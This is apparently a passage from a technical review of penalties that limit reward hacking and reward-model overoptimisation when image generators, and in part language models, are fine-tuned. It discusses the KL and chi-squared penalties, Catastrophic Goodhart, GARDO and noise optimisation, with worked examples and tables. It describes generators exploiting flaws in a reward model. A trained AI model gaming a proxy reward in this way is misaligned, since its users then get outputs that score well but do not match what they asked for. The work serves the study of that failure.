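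Suppose that only one starting noise in 500 can lead to a flyless picture, and that half the pictures from those noises lack the fly. The overall share of flyless pictures is then 0.1%, as in the table, but no β can raise it above 0.2%. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise determines the picture, and training with this penalty has no effect.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that exact tilting requires a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds so much noise in the early steps that the finished picture is independent of the starting noise. The older DDPM sampler, which Deng and colleagues used, has this property in the limit of many small steps. The noise-free samplers common for flow models don't, but users can return to them after training with the memoryless schedule. The percentages in the fly table therefore describe an ideal case, and a run that uses another schedule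 or stops early will produce different percentages.

### What the penalty changed in language models

The derivation of π* does not use the true objective R. Among all generators at the same KL divergence from the base, π* has the highest average score, but it may not have the highest true value. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 language-model experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the divergence grew.

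Gao and colleagues also repeated their reinforcement learning runs with different penalty weights, using a language model and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the score, as the formula for π* would suggest, but did not improve the true reward. It made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected true reward much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

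If the same were true for image generators, choosing β would amount to choosing when to stop training, and a developer would still need human votes or a good held-out reward to decide when. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, and it measures the results with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results too, with half the error of a quadratic.

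Besides the differences between training methods, Gao and colleagues give another reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. A generator can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score or the true reward. A very small, well-targeted change could also alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

### Rare outputs with extreme scores

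Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how extreme this can get. They treat the score as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

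Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any average score, however high, within any KL budget, however small. One way to construct such a model is to raise the share of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. If the base model exceeded t with probability q, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q).

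If c = 10 and the tail is q = 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the extreme outputs make up 1% of the total and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, they make up 0.01% and the divergence falls to 0.002 nats, yet the average score still rises by at least 10. For an exponential tail, q = exp(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases, so raising t no longer reduces it. In the earlier derivation, a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β, so π* doesn't exist.

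A small divergence allows only a small gain in true value if true value is light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, the score can therefore increase without limit while true value stays near the base model's level, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". Their theorem proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, true value grows without bound under π* as β approaches zero, so a weaker penalty is better.

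Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models for language, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random and model-written texts were mostly consistent with light tails. The researchers also searched for texts with extreme scores. If the highest-scoring text they found made up 1% of a model's outputs, that model would be 13 nats from the base model, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

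Light tails alone aren't enough, because errors in practice depend on the output. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs, but its errors on mediocre outputs are large and average zero. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours mediocre outputs, since only they have large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

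Much of this theory fits image generation. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the final output and that each choice fully determines the next state. Both assumptions hold for a diffusion model if each choice is the next noisy image, apart from the complication with the starting noise. Heavy tails in the strict sense are less of a concern, since scores such as CLIP similarity and PickScore have an upper limit.

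However, limiting the score didn't keep the fly in the picture. No picture in that example scores above 9, and the flyless one still takes over at β = 0.25. At a given β, a rare picture takes over if its lead in score outweighs the logarithm of its rarity. The error is also far from independent of true value, because the reward model most overrates the picture without the requested subject.

### A stricter penalty on rare pictures

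Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over x drawn from π, of [π(x) / π₀(x) − 1]

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio between the tuned and base generators, minus one, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. For an image that tuning has made a thousand times as likely, the chi-squared term is 999 and the KL term is 6.9.

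The proposal comes from a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the score S and the true objective R among the base generator's outputs, and let σ_S and σ_R be their standard deviations there. If r is positive and π makes nothing that π₀ could never make, then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, S) − J(π₀, S)] / σ_S − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π₀)] }

If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward has improved. In the fly example with 0.1% flyless pictures, r is 0.82, so the score is a good proxy among the base generator's pictures. At β = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.049, and the actual gain is 0.050. At β = 0.5, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees a gain. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the KL divergence rises from 0.2 to 3, while chi-squared rises from 1.4 to about 256.

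Dropping the constants from the bound gives a new training objective:

maximise J(π, S) − λ · √χ²(π ‖ π₀), with λ = σ_S · √(1 − r²)

For the fly, the best mixture under this objective is about 97.8% stylised flies and 2.2% pictures without a fly, with an average true value of 5.87. No setting of the KL penalty gives an average above 5.39. But the formula for λ requires r, and estimating r requires true values for a sample of the base generator's pictures. The mixture also contains no plain flies, so its higher average comes with less variety.

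If the base generator omits the fly 5% of the time, r falls to −0.64. The score is then no longer a valid proxy even before optimisation, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the difference between the two penalties was small. The base model had a true reward of 16.37, measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight for each method, and the KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs. The experiment is good evidence for using some penalty, but it doesn't establish that chi-squared is better.

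Applying a chi-squared penalty to images would take extra work, because the chi-squared divergence between the tuned and base models' finished images is as hard to compute as the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate divergences of this kind in other environments by training a second network to distinguish the tuned model's behaviour from the base model's. For images, that network would add its own errors.

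### Distance from the base generator and distance from the prompt

The chi-squared divergence has the same limitation as the KL divergence, because it also measures distance from the base generator and not from the meaning of the prompt. Suppose that, given the prompt "a fly", the base generator produces a woodcut of a fly once in a thousand times and a picture without a fly equally often. A generator that always produces the woodcut and one that never draws a fly then have the same KL divergence from the base, log 1,000 or 6.9 nats, and the same chi-squared divergence, 999.

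The stepwise form has the same limitation. It compares two predictions for a noisy picture number by number, so removing a small fly can add less to the penalty than changing the colour of the whole sky. The penalty also depends on which steps change and by how much, but the formula does not give the requested subject more weight than the background.

A low average divergence can also hide a serious failure on a few prompts. If the generator stops drawing the subject for one prompt in a thousand, with a divergence of 6.9 nats on that prompt, and its output for every other prompt is unchanged, the average over all prompts is only 0.007 nats, which a developer monitoring the average would hardly notice.

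The penalty is most useful where the base generator reliably follows the prompt and harmful pictures are rare. Some of the evidence fits this. Deng and colleagues optimised the aesthetic predictor for prompts naming common animals, most of which a base generator of that time could already draw. A strong penalty kept the animals in the pictures, whereas generators trained with a weak penalty ignored the prompts.

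The penalty can limit improvement on harder prompts. Suppose the base generator draws the right number of chairs for "six chairs" only 5% of the time, and a reward model scores correct pictures one point above incorrect ones. At β = 1, the best generator under the penalty still gets the number wrong 87% of the time. Lowering β to 0.25 would cut the error rate to about 26%. In the first version of the fly example, the same change in β would remove the fly from almost every picture.

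## Distance penalties when the generator is retrained

The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty describes the end point of training. Real runs stop earlier, and the path they take depends on what information the training method uses from the reward model. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses only the score of each finished picture, while backpropagation also uses the reward model's gradient. Researchers have used each method with penalties on distance from the base generator.

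### Training on scores and training on gradients

Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as a random draw whose probability the network controls. Let x₀ be the starting noise, x_T the finished picture and c the prompt embedding. The gradient of the average score with respect to the network's weights is then

average of S(x_T) · Σ ∇ log π(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ, c)

where the sum runs over the steps. Following this gradient makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. The reward model only has to supply a number, so an object detector or a person can take its place. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, and DPOK, which Fan and colleagues introduced in the same year, both work this way. DPOK includes a KL penalty and DDPO does not.

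Some prompts score higher than others whatever the generator does, so raw scores are a noisy signal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore compare each picture with others from the same prompt. In a group of G pictures with scores S₁ to S_G, the advantage of picture i is

Aᵢ = [Sᵢ − mean(S₁, …, S_G)] / std(S₁, …, S_G)

If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the mean is 6.5, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If the picture that scored 9 is the one without a fly, training reinforces it most.

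Let ρ be the probability of a step under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that made the picture. The program maximises

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

averaged over pictures and steps. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit, which removes the incentive to push a step's probability further in one update. Clipping restrains single updates, while the KL term restrains the total distance from the base generator.

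A flow model's usual sampler adds no fresh noise, so its steps have no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues add noise at each step and correct the update so that the noisy pictures have the same distribution at every noise level as they would under the usual sampler. They train with 10 steps per picture and go back to the usual 40 after training.

Backpropagation starts from the reward model's gradient with respect to the pixels and carries it back through the sampling steps to the weights. Doing this for every step takes a lot of memory, because the program must store each step's intermediate results. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues proposed together with ImageReward, computes the gradient at one randomly chosen step in the middle of sampling. DRaFT, which Clark and colleagues proposed in 2023, can restrict the gradient to the last few steps or just the last one.

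Training by backpropagation can exploit the reward model's flaws more easily than policy-gradient training can. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the gradient contains a separate correction for each. Policy-gradient training gets one number per picture, so it can reinforce a flaw only after a randomly sampled picture happens to exploit it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) likens reward hacking through the gradient to an adversarial attack on a classifier. This argument is based on how the methods work, not on experiments that compare them at equal reward, and policy-gradient methods also find flaws if they train for long enough.

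### Early tests on a few prompts

*PRDP* reports the clearest early figures, from a test with the aesthetic predictor as the reward and 45 animal names as the prompts. Its own method trains the generator to predict score differences between pairs of pictures, with the KL penalty built in. The table shows averages over 64 pictures per prompt.

| Generator | Aesthetic (target) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
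|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO and PRDP at β = 0.1 both ended up making similar pictures for every prompt. DDPO lost 1.66 points on PickScore's usual scale. When two pictures differ by that much, PickScore predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 84% of the time. At β = 10, PRDP kept about half of DDPO's aesthetic gain, and both held-out rewards ended slightly above their starting values.

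HPSv2 and PickScore reflect both fidelity to the prompt and visual appeal, so they are only an indirect measure of whether the images still show the requested animals. The sample pictures support that reading. The test also used the easy prompts from training. In the paper's main experiments, the penalty weight was 0.00003 or less, far below the values that helped here, even allowing for the narrower reward range in those runs.

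Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, mostly with one prompt per run. They compared DPOK with and without its KL penalty on only one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", using 50 pictures per generator. The generator trained with the penalty scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, while the one trained without it sometimes produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Eight people judged fidelity and quality separately on four prompts and preferred DPOK to supervised training on both. Since both methods used a KL penalty, those votes do not show what the penalty contributed.

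Another of their examples shows that a generator sometimes has to move away from its original output to match the prompt. For the prompt "Four roses", the untuned generator tended to make pictures related to the whiskey brand of that name. After training, it produced flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A penalty strong enough to keep the output where it started would also have preserved the whiskey-related pictures.

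### Three ways to hold back DRaFT

The DRaFT researchers saw reward hacking as a sign that the reward was deficient. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reply that it is inevitable whenever training maximises only the average score. They use "reward hacking" to mean that the generator ends up producing only a very small set of pictures. Their proof formalises the point that a generator gets the highest average score by making its top-scoring picture every time.

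The proof assumes that the generator can reach any distribution, that training finds the optimum and that no broad range of pictures shares the top score. Real networks and training runs don't fully meet these assumptions, but Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only a small set of additional weights. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the reward, so it would hold even for a perfect model of human judgement, in which case the one remaining picture for "a fly" would be an excellent picture of a fly. The proof therefore shows that the generator loses variety, but not that its pictures become less faithful to the prompt.

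The same reasoning explains why dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the reward model, failed as a remedy. The DRaFT researchers tried it at rates above 95% and still saw collapse. Averaged over the random choices, dropout defines another fixed score with its own highest-scoring image.

Jena and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT, on PickScore and on HPSv2, and compared three restraints:

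- **A KL penalty.** They approximate it by the squared difference between the noise predictions of the tuned and base generators, with equal weight at every step.
- **LoRA scaling.** LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. After training, the user multiplies the additions by a number between 0 and 1. If the loss is convex near the tuned weights, this is equivalent to a quadratic penalty on the distance between the tuned and original weights.
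- **Annealed importance guidance (AIG).** This method mixes the predictions of both generators while making a picture.

With t running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture), AIG uses

prediction = γ(t) · base + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned

The version in the user study used γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)², which gives the base generator a 99% share at t = 0.9, 75% at t = 0.5 and 19% at t = 0.1. The base generator determines the layout, where most of the variety arises, and the tuned generator adds the finishing detail.

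The KL penalty was hard to tune. SDXL gave good pictures at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each trial took 32 GPU-hours, whereas LoRA scaling and AIG can be adjusted after a single training run. AIG gave the best combinations of reward and variety, with a larger lead for generators trained on PickScore than for those trained on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to do better than the KL penalty with PickScore and worse with HPSv2.

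This comparison is not a fair test of what a penalty on early steps could do, because the runs computed gradients for both the reward and the penalty only through the last sampling step. AIG, by contrast, intervenes directly in the early steps.

In the user study, 36 people compared sets of nine pictures from AIG and from unrestrained DRaFT, casting more than 1,500 votes. Depending on the generator and reward, AIG won 77% to 87% of the votes on variety and 32% to 58% on quality, with many of the remaining votes being ties. On fidelity to the prompt, 55% to 65% of the votes were ties, and the two methods were practically level for SDXL trained on HPSv2. The study shows that AIG restored variety without a visible loss of fidelity relative to DRaFT. It did not include the KL penalty, LoRA scaling or the untuned generator, so it does not show whether either method was as faithful as the untuned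 generator.

DRaFT seems to have been less faithful to prompts than the base generator, since its CLIP similarity was consistently lower. This alone would be weak evidence, because CLIP similarity also falls when a picture gains detail. But Jena and colleagues noticed that the tuned generators' pictures had become more cartoonish and dreamlike, even for prompts that contained the word "photo". On these prompts, AIG had slightly lower CLIP scores than LoRA scaling, although it did better overall. This is expected, because AIG leaves the late steps to the tuned generator and so protects the layout better than the requested style.

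AIG also can't do much about errors in content. Jena and colleagues point out that it relies on a high-scoring picture existing close to each layout the base generator proposes. That is plausible for changes of style, but there may be no good picture of four wolves close to a layout with three.

### Flow-GRPO and the cost of late changes

Flow-GRPO's penalty has the opposite emphasis from AIG. With v and v₀ for the velocities of the tuned and base generators, σ for the amount of fresh noise and Δt for the length of a step, Liu and colleagues give the KL divergence of one step as

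(Δt/2) · [σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ]² · ‖v − v₀‖²

They set σ to a · √(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant. Substituting this gives

(Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · [(1 − t)/t] · ‖v − v₀‖²

The factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the beginning of sampling, and 9 at t = 0.1, near the end, so the same change in velocity is penalised 81 times as heavily at the later point. Since layout settles early and detail late, the penalty should limit changes to texture and lighting more than changes to the choice and position of objects. The size of this effect in a real run also depends on how much training changes the velocity at each step.

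Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards that directly measure whether an image contains what the prompt requested. For counting, the reward is 1 − |objects made − objects requested| / objects requested, so an image with three dogs instead of four scores 0.75. For text on signs, the reward decreases as the number of wrong characters increases. With a penalty tuned to keep divergence from the original model small and nearly constant, GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy in a separate run rose from 59% to 92%. Four general measures of quality and preference hardly changed on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. When they trained on PickScore without a penalty, the model maintained image quality but produced far less varied images.

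Liu and colleagues also dispute that a KL penalty is just a form of early stopping, as it seemed to be in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments. They report that a penalised run can match the reward of an unpenalised one and still preserve image quality, but needs longer training. Runs by He and colleagues, who trained the same generator on GenEval with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, DiffusionNFT, partly support this. Without a penalty, the generator scored 0.94 on GenEval after 400 steps, and its average HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With a penalty, it needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, but its HPSv3 score was 10.04. Text accuracy, however, rose from 0.58 before training to 0.68 without the penalty and fell to 0.51 with it.

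Two papers from 2026 also find that a moderate penalty helps. *dFlowGRPO* trained a discrete flow model on GenEval, and a penalty with β = 0.01 improved most of the other rewards on DrawBench. *Flow-DPPO* trained a FLUX.2 model on GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together. A penalty weight of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of the three learned scores and raised the final GenEval2 result without lowering any other reward. GenEval2 measures fidelity to the prompt, but it was one of the training targets, so the higher result is not an independent check of fidelity.

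### When a fixed penalty slows learning

The base generator is often bad at what training is meant to improve. As the tuned generator moves away from the base, the distance penalty grows until it outweighs further gains in reward. He et al. demonstrate this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then prompting it for ten.

| Generator | Accuracy, 1 to 9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
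|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

Each generator was retrained for 2,000 steps. The fixed penalty kept the output close to the base generator's but further from the prompt, much as in the calculation for six chairs.

GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to pictures with suspicious scores. It ranks each picture within its batch by the target reward and by two auxiliary scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. With w for the share of the batch that a picture beats on a given score, the measure of suspicion is

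U = w(target) − average of w(auxiliary scores)

A picture that scores higher than 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but higher than only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on the aesthetic predictor, has U = 0.70. At the start of training, the KL penalty applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest U. The program raises that share by a tenth if average disagreement exceeds its recent maximum and lowers it by a tenth if disagreement falls below its recent minimum. In practice, the share stayed near 10%.

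GARDO also favours variety. It multiplies a picture's advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured using a vision network's features. It does this only when the advantage is positive, so that a bad picture gains nothing from being unusual.

The next table compares GARDO with runs that use no penalty and runs that use a fixed penalty. Those runs don't divide by the group's standard deviation. He and colleagues found that leaving out this division slightly reduces reward hacking by itself. Higher variety scores mean that pictures for the same prompt differ more.

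| Target | Method | Steps | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Untuned | – | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text | No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text | β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Text | GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 9.51 | 21.0 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
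| GenEval | β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The runs trained on text are the most direct evidence that a penalty can protect fidelity, because GenEval checks content and was not the training target. The GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.57 without a penalty, but was slightly above 0.63 after 600 steps with either kind of penalty. Most other comparisons of training with and without a penalty have no such test and rely on preference scores or judgements of quality.

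Training on GenEval caused different damage. Content improved even without a penalty, but HPSv3 scores and variety fell sharply. A generator can evidently exploit a reward that checks content at the expense of appearance. GARDO recovered most of the lost HPSv3 score without losing GenEval accuracy, though the fixed penalty preserved HPSv3 better.

GARDO's gate depends on its auxiliary scores making different errors from the target score. The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so only ImageReward can flag an attractive picture that lacks the requested subject. The gate may also penalise faithful pictures when the request is unusual. If the prompt asks for a blurred, gloomy shop sign, a faithful picture could score high on text accuracy but low on both auxiliary scores, which would trigger the penalty.

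### A reference that moves with training

GARDO has a second way to keep the penalty from holding back training. It replaces the reference in the KL term with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates at the latest. The penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the generator instead of the base generator.

In principle, this lets drift accumulate. Suppose that the penalty applies to every picture and that each stage between refreshes reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the base generator's probabilities by exp(S/β), and every later stage multiplies the result by the same factor. After n stages,

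πₙ(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(n · S(x)/β)

which is the same as one stage with a penalty weight of β/n. In the fly example with a rare error, one stage at β = 2 gives 0.6% of pictures without a fly. Four stages give 51%. A refreshed penalty limits how fast the generator moves but sets no limit on how far it goes.

These percentages don't apply to GARDO, because its stages stop well short of their optimum and its gate concentrates the penalty on suspicious pictures. Still, the longer text run is consistent with slow accumulation. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while GenEval fell from 0.65 to 0.60, below the untuned generator's 0.63. HPSv3 and variety also fell slightly. These differences are small, and the table includes no estimate of variation between runs.

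The moving reference may not be the cause, because a fixed one does not prevent such declines. In the penalised DiffusionNFT runs, HPSv3 fell from 11.51 after 400 steps to 10.04 after 1,200, and PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96. Testing whether the moving reference is responsible would require a long GARDO run with the gate in place and the reference frozen. Developers who refresh the reference can still measure divergence from the original base generator, even if the training objective no longer includes it.

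### Remedies aimed at other causes

A KL penalty leaves out kinds of picture that the generator has stopped making, so it can do little to bring them back. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. A measure of visual differences between pictures fell from 0.647 to 0.376 without a penalty and to 0.401 with one, so the penalty prevented only about 9% of the loss. With GARDO, the measure was 0.444.

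The paper's method, DRIFT, scored 0.469 for variety and had the highest PickScore of the training methods compared. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a closely clustered half, which keeps outliers from dominating the update. It also adds noise to the prompt embedding, mostly in the early steps, and rewards each picture for differing from the rest of its group, up to a cap. That reward included the variety measure quoted here, though DRIFT also beat ordinary GRPO on three other measures. The main comparison doesn't test fidelity separately, which matters because a generator can also become more varied by ignoring the prompt, and noise in the prompt embedding could encourage that.

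GRPO-Guard (2025) addresses a fault in the clipping rule. It reports that in flow models the ratio ρ tends to fall below 1, and that the amount it varies differs from step to step. Steps behind high-scoring pictures then rarely reach the upper limit, so clipping fails to restrain them. The method rescales the ratio to make clipping work equally at every step, and evens out gradient sizes across noise levels. Like ordinary clipping, it restrains each update but sets no fixed limit on the total distance.

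Kim and Sim's method instead changes the reward signal that backpropagation follows. They suspect that a reward model is least reliable where its score is "sharp", meaning that a tiny change to the picture can alter it a lot. They therefore replace the score of picture x with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood, which they approximate as

S(x − r · ∇S(x) / ‖∇S(x)‖)

where r is a small distance. The program moves the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest and computes the training gradient there. It makes a similar small move in the generator's weights. A score that depends on an exact pattern of pixels loses much of its value under this procedure, while a score that is high across the whole neighbourhood survives.

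In a DRaFT run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the target, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Sharpness and both held-out scores change as training proceeds, so the correlation does not show that sharpness caused the decline. Results from training with the modified reward are better evidence. With AlignProp, another backpropagation method, PickScore on the HPSv2 test prompts fell from 20.55 to 20.21 after ordinary training but rose to 21.53 with the modified reward. HPS also rose further, from 24.93 to 32.02, so the modification did not work by restraining the generator. With ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore barely changed, from 22.40 before training to 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with the modified reward.

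These scores measure general preference and do not measure fidelity separately. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 raters, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions. Their method should work best against flaws that depend on fine pixel patterns. It offers less protection against a broad bias, such as a preference for saturated colour, because slightly altered versions of an oversaturated picture are still oversaturated and still score well. It also offers less protection against the attractive picture without a fly, because slightly altered versions of that picture have no fly either.

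## Distance penalties when the starting noise is optimised

Noise optimisation leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the noise for one picture at a time. Let z be the noise that goes into a picture and G(z) the picture that the frozen generator makes from it. The program runs a loop:

1. Draw z at random.
2. Generate the picture G(z).
3. Score it with the reward model.
4. Carry the gradient of the score back through the reward model and the sampling steps to z.
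5. Change z slightly in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2.

The fourth step is difficult because the gradient can explode or vanish as it passes back through many sampling steps. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using single-step generators, so 50 rounds take 20 to 50 seconds. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) keeps a 50-step sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Its method, DNO, optimises the fresh noise along with the starting noise. Having about 50 times as many numbers to adjust makes the score rise faster, but each picture still takes three to five minutes.

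### Selecting a picture or climbing to one

Best-of-N runs only the first three steps, on N separate draws, so it needs about a thousand draws to find a picture that the base generator makes once in a thousand times. Following the gradient can find such a picture much sooner, but it can also lead to noise that would practically never occur by chance.

Tang and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each column of the table, they did separate runs with that column's score as the target.

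| Method | Time per picture | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

DNO is clearly the better way to raise a score, but the table doesn't show whether the pictures improved. In a test by Zhai and colleagues with 45 animal prompts, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 9.04 and best-of-50 reached 6.11. GPT-4o chose DNO's picture over the unoptimised one for only 19 of the 45 prompts, and best-of-50's for 25. Neither count differs clearly from an even split, so DNO's extra three points brought no visible advantage.

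Selection also does well when the reward reflects the prompt. Eyring and colleagues tested SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether pictures give objects the right colours, shapes and positions. Climbing on four rewards raised the colour score from 0.55 to 0.78, and an earlier selection method raised it to 0.72. For spatial relations, selection raised the score from 0.174 to 0.222, and climbing raised it to 0.224.

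### Penalties that keep the noise ordinary

The starting noise in FLUX is a vector of 65,536 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its length is nearly always between 254 and 258. A vector of zeros has the highest probability density, but a random draw practically never comes near it. The generator has never trained on inputs near zero and may turn them into pictures unlike any it normally makes. Tang and colleagues blame this for some of the damage that noise optimisation causes.

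ReNO therefore rewards noise of the usual length. With d for the number of values in z, it adds to the reward a small multiple of

K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

which is highest when ‖z‖² = d − 1. The rest of the objective is a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIP similarity. The program also limits the size of each gradient and stops after 50 steps, so the result usually still resembles the first picture. But K itself ignores how the values are arranged. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has almost exactly the right length and looks nothing like random noise.

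DNO uses a stricter test. It splits z into m small groups z₁ to z_m, by default pairs, and computes

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

where I is the identity matrix. For ordinary noise both are close to zero, because the values average zero, have variance 1 and do not depend on one another. Standard inequalities give upper limits p₁ and p₂ on the probability that ordinary noise would produce values this large. DNO then maximises

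score of G(z) + γ · average of [log p₁(M₁) + log p₂(M₂)]

where γ is the penalty weight and the average runs over random reorderings of z. The test is sensitive. If z has 16,384 values and each one shifts by 0.05, p₁ falls below one in ten thousand.

To provoke failures, Tang and colleagues prompted for black animals while rewarding brightness, and for white animals while rewarding darkness. Without the penalty, the optimiser turned a black duck white. With it, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIP similarity and an image-text matching score. The benefit was smaller with learned rewards, which pushed the noise less far from normal. When the target was the aesthetic predictor, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and hardly slowed the rise in the aesthetic score.

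*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) brings these penalties into one framework and proposes its own, which has two parts. The moment part pulls the average value towards 0 and the average squared value towards 1. For large d, the second condition is equivalent to ReNO's. The spectral part shuffles the values, splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and compares the average strength of each group of 16 frequencies with the level expected of random noise. It serves the same purpose as M₂ but is much faster to compute.

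The main experiment used FLUX as a one-step generator, with animal names as prompts, and optimised for the aesthetic predictor's score over 500 steps. HPSv2 and ImageReward served as held-out rewards. Without a penalty, the aesthetic score rose while both held-out rewards fell steadily, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artefacts. With the new penalty, all three scores were higher at every checkpoint than with ReNO's or DNO's penalty. The penalised run also reached a higher aesthetic score than the unpenalised one in the same number of steps, so ordinary-looking noise seems to help the optimiser as well as restrain it. However, all the penalties had the same weight, which may have suited some better than others, and the experiment included no human votes or separate test of fidelity.

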